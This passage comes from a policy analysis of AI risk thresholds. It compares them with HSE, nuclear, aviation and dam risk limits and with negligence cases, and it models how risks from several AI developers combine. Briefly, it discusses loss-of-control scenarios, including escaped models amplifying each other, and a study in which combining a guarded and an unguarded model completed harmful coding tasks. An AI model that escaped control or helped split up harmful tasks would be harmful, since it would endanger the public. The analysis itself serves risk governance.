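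### Does the standard punish firms with hindsight?

After an explosion, a risk of 1 in 100,000 can look like an obvious danger. The reverse burden of proof makes this worse, because the accident may be strong evidence that the firm failed to keep people safe. The firm must then defend a decision it made years earlier.

The courts are aware of the problem of hindsight. In *Marshall*, Lord Oaksey approved the principle that a court should use the best assessment anyone could have made immediately before the accident. Mustill, the judge in the shipyard deafness case, warned that documents picked out for a trial were once part of "a flood of print" in which employers were bound to miss some items. In *Baker*, Lord Saville thought the dissenters relied too much on hindsight, but Lord Kerr replied that nobody needed hindsight to understand a warning printed in the code.

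A firm's best protection is a dated record of the precautions it considered and why it rejected some of them. An AI developer therefore has a reason to write its analysis before a release, even though a prosecutor could later use a careless one against the developer.

### Does industry practice return as good practice?

HSE's list of good practice includes industry practice, so a standard meant to go beyond what competitors do can end up measuring firms against them. Good practice is in theory only the minimum, but a firm that can skip further analysis once it gets there has little reason to look for anything better. In *Baker*, employers worked to a 90-decibel limit for more than 15 years, although cheap ear protectors could have saved some workers' hearing.

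HSE's main safeguard is that good practice must be relevant and up to date, and the regulator, not the industry, decides whether it is. The safeguard works only if the regulator keeps checking industry practice. HSE's inspectors had concentrated on noise above 90 decibels, which helped convince the courts that employers could do the same.

AI developers would find it harder to rely on their safety frameworks than the knitting firms did to rely on the noise code. An expert committee wrote that code, an advisory body representing both sides of industry recommended it, and a government department published it. Developers write their own frameworks and can weaken them when competition increases. Under Lord Dyson's exceptions, a court would have good reason to examine how developers set their standards before accepting them as a measure of what was safe.

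## Fixed limits on risk in other industries

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) accepts cost as a reason to leave out a precaution only if the risk is below an upper limit. Regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft, dams and chemical sites use similar numerical limits, and people who want absolute thresholds for AI often cite these limits.

### The case for a fixed limit

The main argument for fixed limits is fairness. Suppose a chemical plant gives each of its 20 neighbours a 1 in 500 chance of death every year, and that removing the danger would cost £5 million a year. On average, one neighbour would die every 25 years. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, removing the danger is worth £80,000 a year. The cost is more than 60 times the benefit, so the owner could probably refuse to pay it. Yet each neighbour would have about a 5% chance of dying in an accident there within 25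 years, for the benefit of customers who live elsewhere. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would force the owner to make the plant 20 times safer or close it. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) calls this an equity-based approach, which starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection.

A limit also works when a whole industry is careless. The shipyard workers in *Thompson* could not point to a quieter yard. A limit on noise would have bound every yard at once, so none could have complained that its rivals were gaining an advantage. But the limit has to be set at the right level. The knitting firms in *Baker* had a limit that was too high to protect Mrs Baker.

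Finally, a regulator can set a limit before any company has invested billions in a plant that would fail it, though in practice regulators have often been late. Behrens and Özcan observe in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that several high-risk industries got thresholds only after an accident drew attention. The United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed. By then the government already owned many dams that any new rule would have to accommodate.

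### HSE's tolerability framework

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) draws its framework as a triangle, with the greatest risks at the top. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits, and HSE would rule out the activity unless the operator can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and HSE would not usually require further action to reduce them, although the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions continues. The tolerable region lies between these two. Here people put up with a risk for the sake of jobs, electricity or other benefits, though not everyone may have agreed to it, on condition that the operator keeps it as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

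| Boundary | Applies to | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable above | A worker | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Unacceptable above | A member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Unacceptable above | An accident at one site that kills 50 or more people | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| Broadly acceptable below | A worker or a member of the public | 1 in a million a year |

For a factory's neighbour, the ALARP region therefore runs from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in a million, a factor of 100.

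The upper limits are quite lax. Someone who spent 40 years at the limit for workers would have about a 4% chance of dying from the job. Most industries are much safer than that. In 1999–2000 about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in accidents at work, and HSE admits that its limits "rarely bite". An individual limit is most useful when a small group faces much greater danger than the average. HSE also describes the numbers as guidelines to apply with common sense, so they are less fixed than the triangle suggests.

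### Where HSE's numbers came from

The framework grew out of the public planning inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE published them in 1988 and revised them in 1992.

HSE based its limit for workers on the most dangerous ordinary jobs. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) puts the highest risk of death that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted at around 1 in 1,000 a year. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. HSE set the limit for the public ten times lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. It chose 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable because risks of that size, such as electrocution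 at home, don't change how people behave.

Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a nuclear station at Hinkley Point, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, noting that such stations could broadly meet it. The benchmark therefore reflected feasibility as well as safety.

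The limit for large accidents came from Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and chemical installations on the Thames. HSE studied the site, the owners made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. In 1992 HSE described that risk as 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident with more than 1,500 casualties, but its 2001 criterion uses the same frequency for 50 deaths. Casualties can include the injured, so the two figures may be compatible, but HSE does not explain in its account of the criterion how it got from one to the other.

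These limits partly reflect the levels of risk already found in dangerous industries. But once HSE had published them, they did not change with industry practice. If mining had become more dangerous in 1995, mine owners could not have used their own worse record to raise the limit.

### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies. It does not show how many people would die together, so HSE needs a separate limit for societal risk, the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. Suppose 1,000 people live near each of two plants, and each person's risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. At the first plant, accidents kill one person at a time, about once a century. At the second, the only possible accident kills all 1,000 people, with a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year. The individual risks and expected deaths are the same at both plants, but most people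 would regard the second differently.

Engineers display it with an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency *F* of accidents that kill *N* or more people. To find a point on the curve, they add up the frequencies of every accident that is at least that deadly:

F(N) = sum of fᵢ over all accidents i with nᵢ ≥ N

Here fᵢ is the yearly frequency of accident i and nᵢ is the number of people it would kill. Suppose a site has three possible accidents. One kills 5 people and has a frequency of 1 in 1,000 a year, another kills 60 at 1 in 10,000, and the worst kills 300 at 1 in 20,000. The first accident is too small to count towards F(50), so:

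F(50) = 1/10,000 + 1/20,000 = 3/20,000, or about 1 in 6,700 a year

This is below 1 in 5,000, so the site meets HSE's criterion.

A criterion for every size of accident needs a line, usually of the form F(N) = C/Nᵃ. The exponent *a* sets how much rarer deadlier accidents must be. If *a* is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. If *a* is 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which builds in a special aversion to disasters. HSE's criterion fixes one point but no slope, and the choice of slope can determine whether a site is tolerable. With *a* equal to 1, a line through HSE's point has C = 50/5,000 = 0.01, and the limit for 300 deaths is 1 in 30,000. The site in the example would then fail, because its worst accident has a frequency of 1 in 20,000.

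### Nuclear, aviation, dam and Dutch limits

Other regulators limit different things, so it makes little sense to rank their numbers by size.

| Regime | What the figure covers | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear sites | Accidents that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year, with an objective of 1 in 10 million |
| US nuclear plants | Severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |
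| Airliners | Each type of failure that would be catastrophic | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| US Bureau of Reclamation dams | Expected deaths from a dam's failure | 0.001 a year |
| Dutch hazardous sites | Death of someone always present at one spot | 1 in a million a year |

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors numerical targets in pairs, an upper Basic Safety Level and a lower Basic Safety Objective. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results* equates the objective with the Health and Safety Executive's (HSE's) broadly acceptable region. The accident targets are not legal limits, and ONR traces them to arguments at public inquiries and to government policy statements. They are stricter than the rule for other industries. A line with a slope of 1 through HSE's point would allow an accident with 100 or more deaths once in 10,000 years, ten times as often as the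 nuclear Basic Safety Level.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set safety goals in 1986 and uses the chance of core damage as a more practical test of whether plants meet them. According to the forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, France, Finland, Canada and Russia use 1 in 100,000 for core damage, ten times stricter than the American figure. For a large release of radioactivity, the post gives the American figure as 1 in 100,000, while Behrens and Özcan give 1 in a million. They probably differ because the NRC proposed the stricter number in 1986 but later settled on the looser one for large early releases.

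Aviation's limit of one in a billion applies to a single type of failure in a single hour of flight, so it is less strict than it sounds next to the other limits in the table. Regulators started from the historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, roughly a tenth of which were caused by failures in the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited all such failures together to 1 in 10 million per hour. They then assumed that an airliner has about 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure and allowed each a hundredth of the total. If these failures happened at the maximum allowed rate and each killed everyone on board, a passenger who flew 50 hours a year would face a 1 in 200,000 risk of death each year. That is five times the Dutch limit for people living near a chemical plant, although passengers choose to fly.

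In 2011, the Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many of the large dams in the American West, used a guideline of 0.001 expected deaths a year. A dam whose failure would kill 10 people could have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, but one that would kill 1,000 could have a 1 in a million chance. Exceeding the guideline strengthens the case for repairs but does not automatically close the dam, which may protect people from floods.

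Dutch rules make the limit of 1 in a million binding for homes near hazardous sites. The calculation assumes a person who never leaves the spot. Primatech's *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (2012) explains that this gives the highest risk anyone could face there, not the risk to any real resident. For societal risk, Dutch planners traditionally used a guide value of F(N) = 0.001/N². For accidents that kill 50 or more people, this gives a limit of 1 in 2.5 million a year, which is 500 times stricter than HSE's criterion.

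Much of that gap arises because HSE's figure applies to existing plants, which are expensive to change, whereas the Dutch figure mainly guides decisions about what to build near them. HSE is also stricter about new housing. It advises against most significant developments where individual risk exceeds 10 in a million a year, partly because refusing permission costs much less than rebuilding a plant.

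### Comparisons inside absolute limits

The American safety goals for nuclear plants are defined relative to everyday risks, although they look absolute. A plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already face, and no more than 0.1% to the risk of fatal cancer in the surrounding area. NRC staff put the ordinary risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal allows a plant to add about 5 in 10 million.

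A safety goal tied to the accidental death rate can change with that rate. Drug overdoses have raised America's rate above its 1980s level, so recalculating the goal for nuclear plants would loosen it for reasons unrelated to reactors. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* notes that regulators still use the 1980s figures, so the NRC's goal has not loosened.

European railway engineers have a similar rule called MEM, for minimum endogenous mortality. It starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group, which is that of children between about 5 and 15. The standard calculation puts this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new transport system may add at most a twentieth of this, or 1 in 100,000 a year, because one person may depend on about 20 technical systems at once. Child mortality in Europe has since fallen, so recalculating the limit would make it stricter.

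The French rail principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good") explicitly requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. This resembles the competitor clauses in AI safety frameworks, except that GAMAB's baseline can only become stricter. If existing metro lines cause two deaths per billion journeys and a new line causes only one, the regulator can make one the baseline for the next line. The regulator would refuse permission for a line expected to cause five, so five would never become the baseline.

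A careless AI developer needs no such permission to enter the market, and rivals can use its model as a baseline as soon as it goes on sale. GAMAB's baseline holds because someone other than the competitors controls who may enter the market, and because a newcomer has to match a system with an acceptable record. An AI developer could adopt the second requirement on its own by comparing its model only with the safest one on the market, but it can't create outside control over market entry by itself.

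GAMAB never requires an improvement, and its use of "overall" lets a designer offset worse doors with better brakes. It also permits twice as many deaths if the number of journeys doubles and the death rate per journey stays the same.

### Are the estimates good enough?

A limit of 1 in 100,000 is only as useful as the operator's estimate of the risk. HSE concedes that its own figures are "unavoidably broad estimates", especially for very rare accidents. Core damage in nuclear reactors is one of the few cases where there is enough experience to check such estimates.

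Power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Accidents at three sites have destroyed five cores: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. This count leaves out smaller accidents, such as the partial fuel melts at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980.

If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of accidents by now would be two, and the chance of three or more would be about 32%. The record is therefore compatible with the American figure but does not prove that reactors met it. If the frequency were 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more would be only about 1 in 900, so the world's reactors as a group have almost certainly not been that safe. An American study in 1975 estimated 1 in 20,000 for reactors of the time, which looks somewhat optimistic but is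 within a factor of about three of the observed rate if Fukushima counts as one accident.

Newer reactor designs may well be safer, but it will take a long time to confirm this from experience. If each reactor had a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an accident per year, a fleet of 440 would have one about every 230 years on average.

The accidents also show where the estimates went wrong. At Three Mile Island, operators misread their instruments and switched off the emergency cooling. At Chernobyl, staff disabled one safety system after another for a test. In 1992 HSE thought good design could keep such human factors from raising the chance of a large release as much as tenfold. It also expected very remote natural events to add very little to the risk from modern stations. In 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors at Fukushima. Those were older Japanese reactors, so the accident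 does not refute HSE's judgement about modern designs, but it is a reason to avoid leaving out risks that are hard to calculate.

Defenders of limits can answer that a rough estimate is enough if the operator leaves a margin. If an estimate could be ten times too low, the operator can aim for a tenth of the limit. The nuclear record suggests that a tenfold margin is about right for a mature technology with decades of data on its components. HSE adds that risk analysis can often establish which of two designs is better protected against serious human error, even when it cannot predict how often such errors will happen, so comparisons are easier than absolute estimates in the nuclear industry too.

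### Risks that add up

A limit on each plant does not limit the total risk people face from several plants. Someone who lived near five plants, each at HSE's public limit of 1 in 10,000, would face a risk of 1 in 2,000. HSE applies its limit for large accidents to a "single major industrial activity", which can mean everything one company controls at one location, so two companies on neighbouring sites would each get a full allowance.

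In 1988 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, across a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. With 20 reactors, each could have a risk of 1 in 200,000 a year, but with 40 the limit for each would fall to 1 in 400,000. A company applying to build the first reactor could not know how many others would follow. In 1992 HSE went back to limiting the risk from each plant, because competing utilities might propose reactors one at a time, with designs whose risks nobody yet knew.

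The usual solution is to divide a total allowance in advance, as MEM does among 20 technical systems and aviation does among 100 types of failure. This works if the assumed number is roughly right and someone keeps count, but often no one is responsible for doing so. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* found that no single body had an overall duty to keep risks ALARP across the nuclear sector, and recommended dividing up risk from the top down in defence and decommissioning.

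### When a limit becomes a target

An operator that has met a limit may see no reason to reduce risk further, as happened with the 90-decibel noise limit. The framework used by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) is meant to prevent this by requiring operators already below the limit to keep reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). American radiation rules have long done the same, setting maximum doses and a separate duty to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable".

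The NRC now proposes to drop that duty. McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the dose limits would stay and that a "graded approach" with specified actions would replace the general duty. Supporters of the change have a serious complaint about the existing rule. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist interviewed in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (Brumfiel, 2026), considers the idea behind it fair but says that in practice it forced companies into ever more stringent measures and left them unsure what counted as reasonable. If the specified actions require little at ordinary doses, many employers will treat the maximum dose as their working standard.

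British critics make the opposite complaint, that operators and inspectors treat guidance as compulsory and keep adding to it. The UK government's review cites a developer that added expensive air filters to a reactor design, cutting emissions by an amount equal to one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The review recommends aligning regulators' numerical targets with the government's definitions of tolerable risk and with international levels, and replacing the test of gross disproportion with one of plain proportionality.

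The government accepted that the framework needed review and promised an expert panel. Reed Smith's *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation* says the panel was due to report by June 2026. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that, at the end of September, some key clarifications, including on how to define risk, were more than 90 days late. Meanwhile, ONR had consulted on new safety assessment principles. It expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026).

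## Whether one developer's caution lowers the total risk

A nuclear operator can't ask for a looser limit on the grounds that another company's reactor is less safe, but several AI developers' frameworks allow something close to this. The reasoning is that once a careless rival has released a dangerous model, a developer adds little to the total risk by weakening its own safeguards to match. Whether this is true depends on how the risks from different developers combine.

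### Misuse, accidents and loss of control

Suppose every attacker knows all the models on the market and picks the most helpful one. The total risk of misuse is then the risk from the worst model:

total = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Here pᵢ is the yearly chance of a successful attack if developer i's model were the only one available. If a careful developer's risk is 1% and a careless rival's is 5%, the total is 5%. It stays at 5% whether the careful developer weakens its safeguards to match the rival's or improves them until its risk is 0.1%. Only the rival can lower the total, so on these assumptions the argument for matching is correct.

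Accidents in ordinary use grow with the number of users, so the total is a weighted sum:

total = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + uₙhₙ

Here uᵢ is the number of people who use developer i's model and hᵢ is the yearly rate of injury per user. Suppose the careful developer has 100 million users and injures one in 10 million each year, while the careless one has 10 million users and injures five in 10 million. Together they cause 10 + 5 = 15 injuries a year. If the careful developer's injury rate rises to match its rival's, the total rises to 50 + 5 = 55.

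Keeping strict safeguards wouldn't increase total injuries, even if it drove users to the rival. If all 100 million of the careful developer's users left, the rival would injure 55 people a year, the same number as if the careful developer had matched the rival's safeguards. If only some left, fewer people would be injured.

For loss of control, each developer's system might fail on its own, and one failure could be enough for a catastrophe. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is:

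total = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If two developers each have an independent 1% chance of failure per year, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%, slightly less than 2% because both might fail in the same year. If one developer's risk is 1% and the other's is 5%, the total is 5.95%. If the more cautious developer matches the other's 5%, the total rises to 9.75%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all developers train their models in similar ways and would fail for the same reason, the total risk is closer to that of the riskiest developer alone. The total could also be higher than the formula gives because, as Williams and colleagues point out, several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour.

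The forum post *marginal risk is bs* argues that one developer's share of the risk can't be negligible when there are only three to ten frontier developers, since it should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter replies that this fails when the danger is already very high, and gives an example in which a third developer raises the total only from 86.4% to 89.28%. The arithmetic is right, but the third developer adds so little only because disaster is already likely without it. When each developer's risk is 1%, a second developer almost doubles the total.

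### What a developer must know about its rival

Even for misuse, a developer that wants to rely on the maximum has to judge its rival correctly. According to Williams and colleagues, it must establish that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

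Developers find it hard to judge the risk of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards while still unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete or flattering. The rival may also keep some of its safeguards secret, or get the same protection from a different technique. Developers can reduce these problems by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but a careless rival has little reason to cooperate.

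A developer with an 80% chance of getting each of the three steps right would get all three right only about half the time, assuming the errors were independent. Competitive pressure may also bias the developer toward concluding that its rival is worse.

The third step depends on how attackers behave. Williams and colleagues give three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay level:

- Awareness: attackers know that the rival's model would help them. The brief calls this questionable, since the rival may not have published what its model can do.
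- Low switching costs: attackers can easily move to the rival's model. This is probably true in most cases, but a model that people must run on their own computers can be harder to use than a chatbot.
- No complementarities: using both models gives attackers no extra advantage. The brief considers this unlikely.

If the first two conditions hold for only some attackers, the careful developer's safeguards can still lower the total risk considerably. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a certain attack, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success using a poorly guarded model and a 1 in 10,000 chance using a well-guarded one. If 60 of them know about the careless developer's model and can use it, and the other 40 use the careful developer's model, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.064 a year. If the careful developer drops its safeguards to the same level as the careless one's, that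 number rises by 56% to 0.1.

There is some experimental evidence against the third condition. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that a strong, well-guarded model and a weaker, poorly guarded one together completed 43% of the harmful coding tasks in one test, while neither completed more than about 3% alone. The tasks were synthetic, another AI model graded the results, and all the models are now old. But the strong model helped without breaking its own rules, so a developer cannot tell how much its model adds to the danger just by counting the harmful requests the model refuses.

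*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), a later study, tested models separately. It found that the choice of model had a larger effect than the other factors examined on how much help a would-be criminal got, and that models with weaker guardrails helped more. This supports the idea that attackers benefit from choosing among models. But even the most helpful models rarely gave more than basic information available online, so in these scenarios the worst model on the market added little danger. A competitor's carelessness therefore justifies less caution only if its model is also capable enough to add significant danger.

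### How small increases add up

Risk creep can also happen when developers weaken safeguards step by step. Suppose a developer raises the risk by 5%, for instance from 2% to 2.1%, and calls the increase small. If it and its rivals do this ten times, each time starting from the new level, the risk ends up about 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and distinguish it from a sudden race to the bottom, in which one careless developer prompts many others to lower their safeguards at once.

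A developer can avoid the slow version by measuring from a fixed starting point. If it allows a total increase of at most 10% over the risk in January 2026, for example, it can take one 5% step but not two, because a second would bring the total to 10.25%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers say which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects using all available models as the baseline, because some widely available models lack adequate safeguards and can already do significant harm. Almost any new model would look acceptable against that baseline.

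Developers who judge their safety against competitors can make things worse by counting models that those competitors have not yet released. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival does not prevent both companies from repeatedly weakening their safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's block 90%. If the rival lowers its rate to 80% and later to 60%, OpenAI could lower its own to 81% and then 61% without breaking this promise. The share of attempts that get past OpenAI's safeguards would rise from 5% to 39%, almost eightfold.

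Two developers that had both made the promise could not undercut each other, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. But one developer that has not made it is enough to lead the rest to weaken theirs. OpenAI therefore has to rely mostly on its other condition, that an adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. That condition can limit the total risk only if OpenAI adds up its adjustments instead of judging each one separately.

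### What a careful developer gives up

The best argument against holding back is that a cautious developer may lose the influence and the safety research that would have made everyone safer. This can be true, but the benefit has to be large enough to outweigh the added risk. If two developers' systems might independently cause a loss of control, with a 1% risk from the careful developer and 5% from its rival, the total risk is 5.95%. If the careful developer matches its rival to stay at the frontier and its own risk rises to 5%, its research and influence must cut both developers' risks by about 40% to bring the total back to 5.95%. The required cut is larger if the developer would have kept some influence by staying careful.

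The reply is much stronger for a long pause than for an ordinary safeguard. A company could lose its best researchers if it went a year without new models, but it is unlikely to lose them over a filter for weapons questions. Williams and colleagues add that strong safeguards can prepare a company for future regulation.

### Formal models of safety races

Economists have tried to work out how rivals would respond to one developer's restraint. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to improve its models' capabilities. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research.

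In the main scenario, all three labs spend half their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If one lab almost stops this research, its rivals cut their share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. A common rule that slows all three labs equally lowers the risk to 6%. One lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of that reduction, but 18 percentage points is not negligible. Most of the 18 points come from the lab's own slowdown, since the risk would still fall to about 61% if its rivals did not slow at all.

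These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real danger. They also concern the speed of research, so they are little help in deciding whether to weaken a misuse filter. Whether rivals slow down depends on the size of the prize relative to what each lab would keep anyway. If the prize were smaller, rivals would respond to a little restraint by speeding up.

The earliest well-known model deals with safety precautions directly. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each one chooses

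s = μ / (e × n)

or 1 if this is greater than 1. Here *n* is the number of teams, μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners, and *e* measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. If μ and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and face a 50% risk of disaster. With five teams the risk is 80%.

If one of two teams commits to complete safety and the other doesn't react, the same equations show the risk falling only from 50% to about 44%, because the careful team usually loses. If the other team knows about the commitment and adjusts, it can be more careful and still probably win, so it raises its safety level to about 0.82 and the risk falls to about 12%. Caution can therefore spread without an agreement, but only if the rival believes the commitment and no third team is ready to take the rival's place.

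Researchers disagree about whether the scale of the danger makes competitors hold back. Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it does not, because a catastrophe would harm every competitor no matter who caused it, so the harm cancels out when each one compares moving first with waiting. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) argue in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that a high enough risk makes constant racing unsustainable, while at intermediate levels both racing and mutual restraint can last.

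The two models differ mainly in what each competitor expects its rival to do. Tan's players are already in a race and assume the other will keep going, so waiting gains them nothing. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other and can change speed at any time, so one firm's pause can lead to another's. In their model, the most advanced firm alone determines the risk, just as the least safe AI system determines the risk of misuse, so a pause by the leader matters much more than one by a firm that is behind.

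For restraint to last, firms must also be able to see when a rival pauses. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities until release. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they show that if firms are slow to detect that a rival has stopped, both may race until disaster, even when each would stop if the other did. Armstrong and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information. If both teams in the example above knew each other's capabilities, the risk would rise from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows its rival is close behind cuts more corners. But in their model, each team chooses a safety level only once and cannot respond to what its rival does later. AI developers release new systems every few months, so Fudenberg and Koh's models seem more realistic on this point.

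### Do rivals copy caution or carelessness?

The record of AI developers so far supports both answers. Safety frameworks spread from one company to the twelve that METR counted, but clauses about competitors spread with them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a sentence from its framework saying that its adoption of safeguards might depend on other companies, but it still allowed for lower security if other public models with similar capabilities had weaker security.

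None of this proves that one company copied another, since the companies all faced similar pressures at the same time. It is also hard to tell from published policies whether the safeguards themselves became stronger or weaker.

An experiment offers more direct evidence, though not about AI companies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves gave a larger immediate reward but increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying.

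The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum chance of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. In a later, unplanned analysis, they found that an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose an unsafe one in the next round. Players were also more likely to switch to safe moves after the opponent had played safely. However, the setback in this game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI catastrophe would also hurt rivals and the public.

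Customers may reward caution too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a theoretical market in which businesses that build on an AI model bear some of the costs when it is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. Competition among these businesses generally leads the model's provider to invest more in safety. This incentive could work well for failures that hurt the customer, such as a chatbot embarrassing the bank that uses it, but less well for a weapon risk that falls mostly on people who are not customers.

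### How courts treat "it would have happened anyway"

A developer sued by an injured person may argue that its weak safeguards made no difference because the attacker would have used a rival's model instead. This argument can sound strong because courts normally ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. But judges have relaxed that test in several cases with more than one careless defendant.

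In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He could not show whose gun it came from. California's Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he had not caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman alleged that a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy gave her tumours years later. Many companies had made the drug, and she could not identify which one had made her mother's pills. The same court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it could prove that it had not made the pills.

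The House of Lords faced a similar problem in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and doctors had no way to determine which exposure had caused their cancer. The judges held that a worker only had to prove that an employer had materially increased the risk.

These rulings would help someone whose attacker had used several chatbots and left no record of which one mattered. But market shares would be a poor guide for dividing liability among AI developers. Every company's version of the drug in *Sindell* was equally dangerous, whereas a developer with half the market might have caused very little of the harm if its safeguards were good.

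The argument that a rival's model would have helped the attacker anyway raises a different problem, because a developer can make it even when everyone knows which model the attacker used. In a similar situation, where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone, American courts generally treat both fires as causes. Williams and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a miner who works at five companies' asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would make him ill. Each company could say that he would have become ill without its mine, yet some courts would hold all five liable, since otherwise each careless company could escape liability by pointing to the other four.

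A rival's model that the attacker never used is a weaker excuse than a second fire that helped cause the damage, because the unused model contributed nothing to the harm. Under a strict "but for" test, a developer could still argue that the attacker would have used the rival's model instead. The injured person would also have to show that the developer was careless and should be liable for someone else's crime. Even so, a calculation that the developer's marginal risk was zero would not be a safe defence.

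### Evidence that would settle the question

For misuse, researchers most need to know what attackers do after a model refuses to help. They could give volunteers harmless stand-in tasks and a free choice of models, then tighten the safeguards on one model. If nearly everyone switched and did just as well, the total risk would be close to the maximum, meaning the risk from the riskiest model. If many gave up or did worse, one developer's safeguards would be valuable even with a careless rival on the market. Researchers should also repeat the tests of combined models with current systems.

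For accidents, developers could publish injury rates before and after they change a safeguard, along with the number of users who left. For loss of control, evaluators could run the same tests on several developers' models. If the same situations make all the models misbehave, the failures are not independent, and adding up each developer's risk would overstate the total.

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 and Anthropic's delay that November could show how rivals respond to restraint. If other developers then slowed their training, that would support the hope that caution spreads; if they sped up, it would support the case for matching. To find out, outsiders would need dated records of how much computing power each company used for training.

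## Whether AI risk can be measured against a fixed limit

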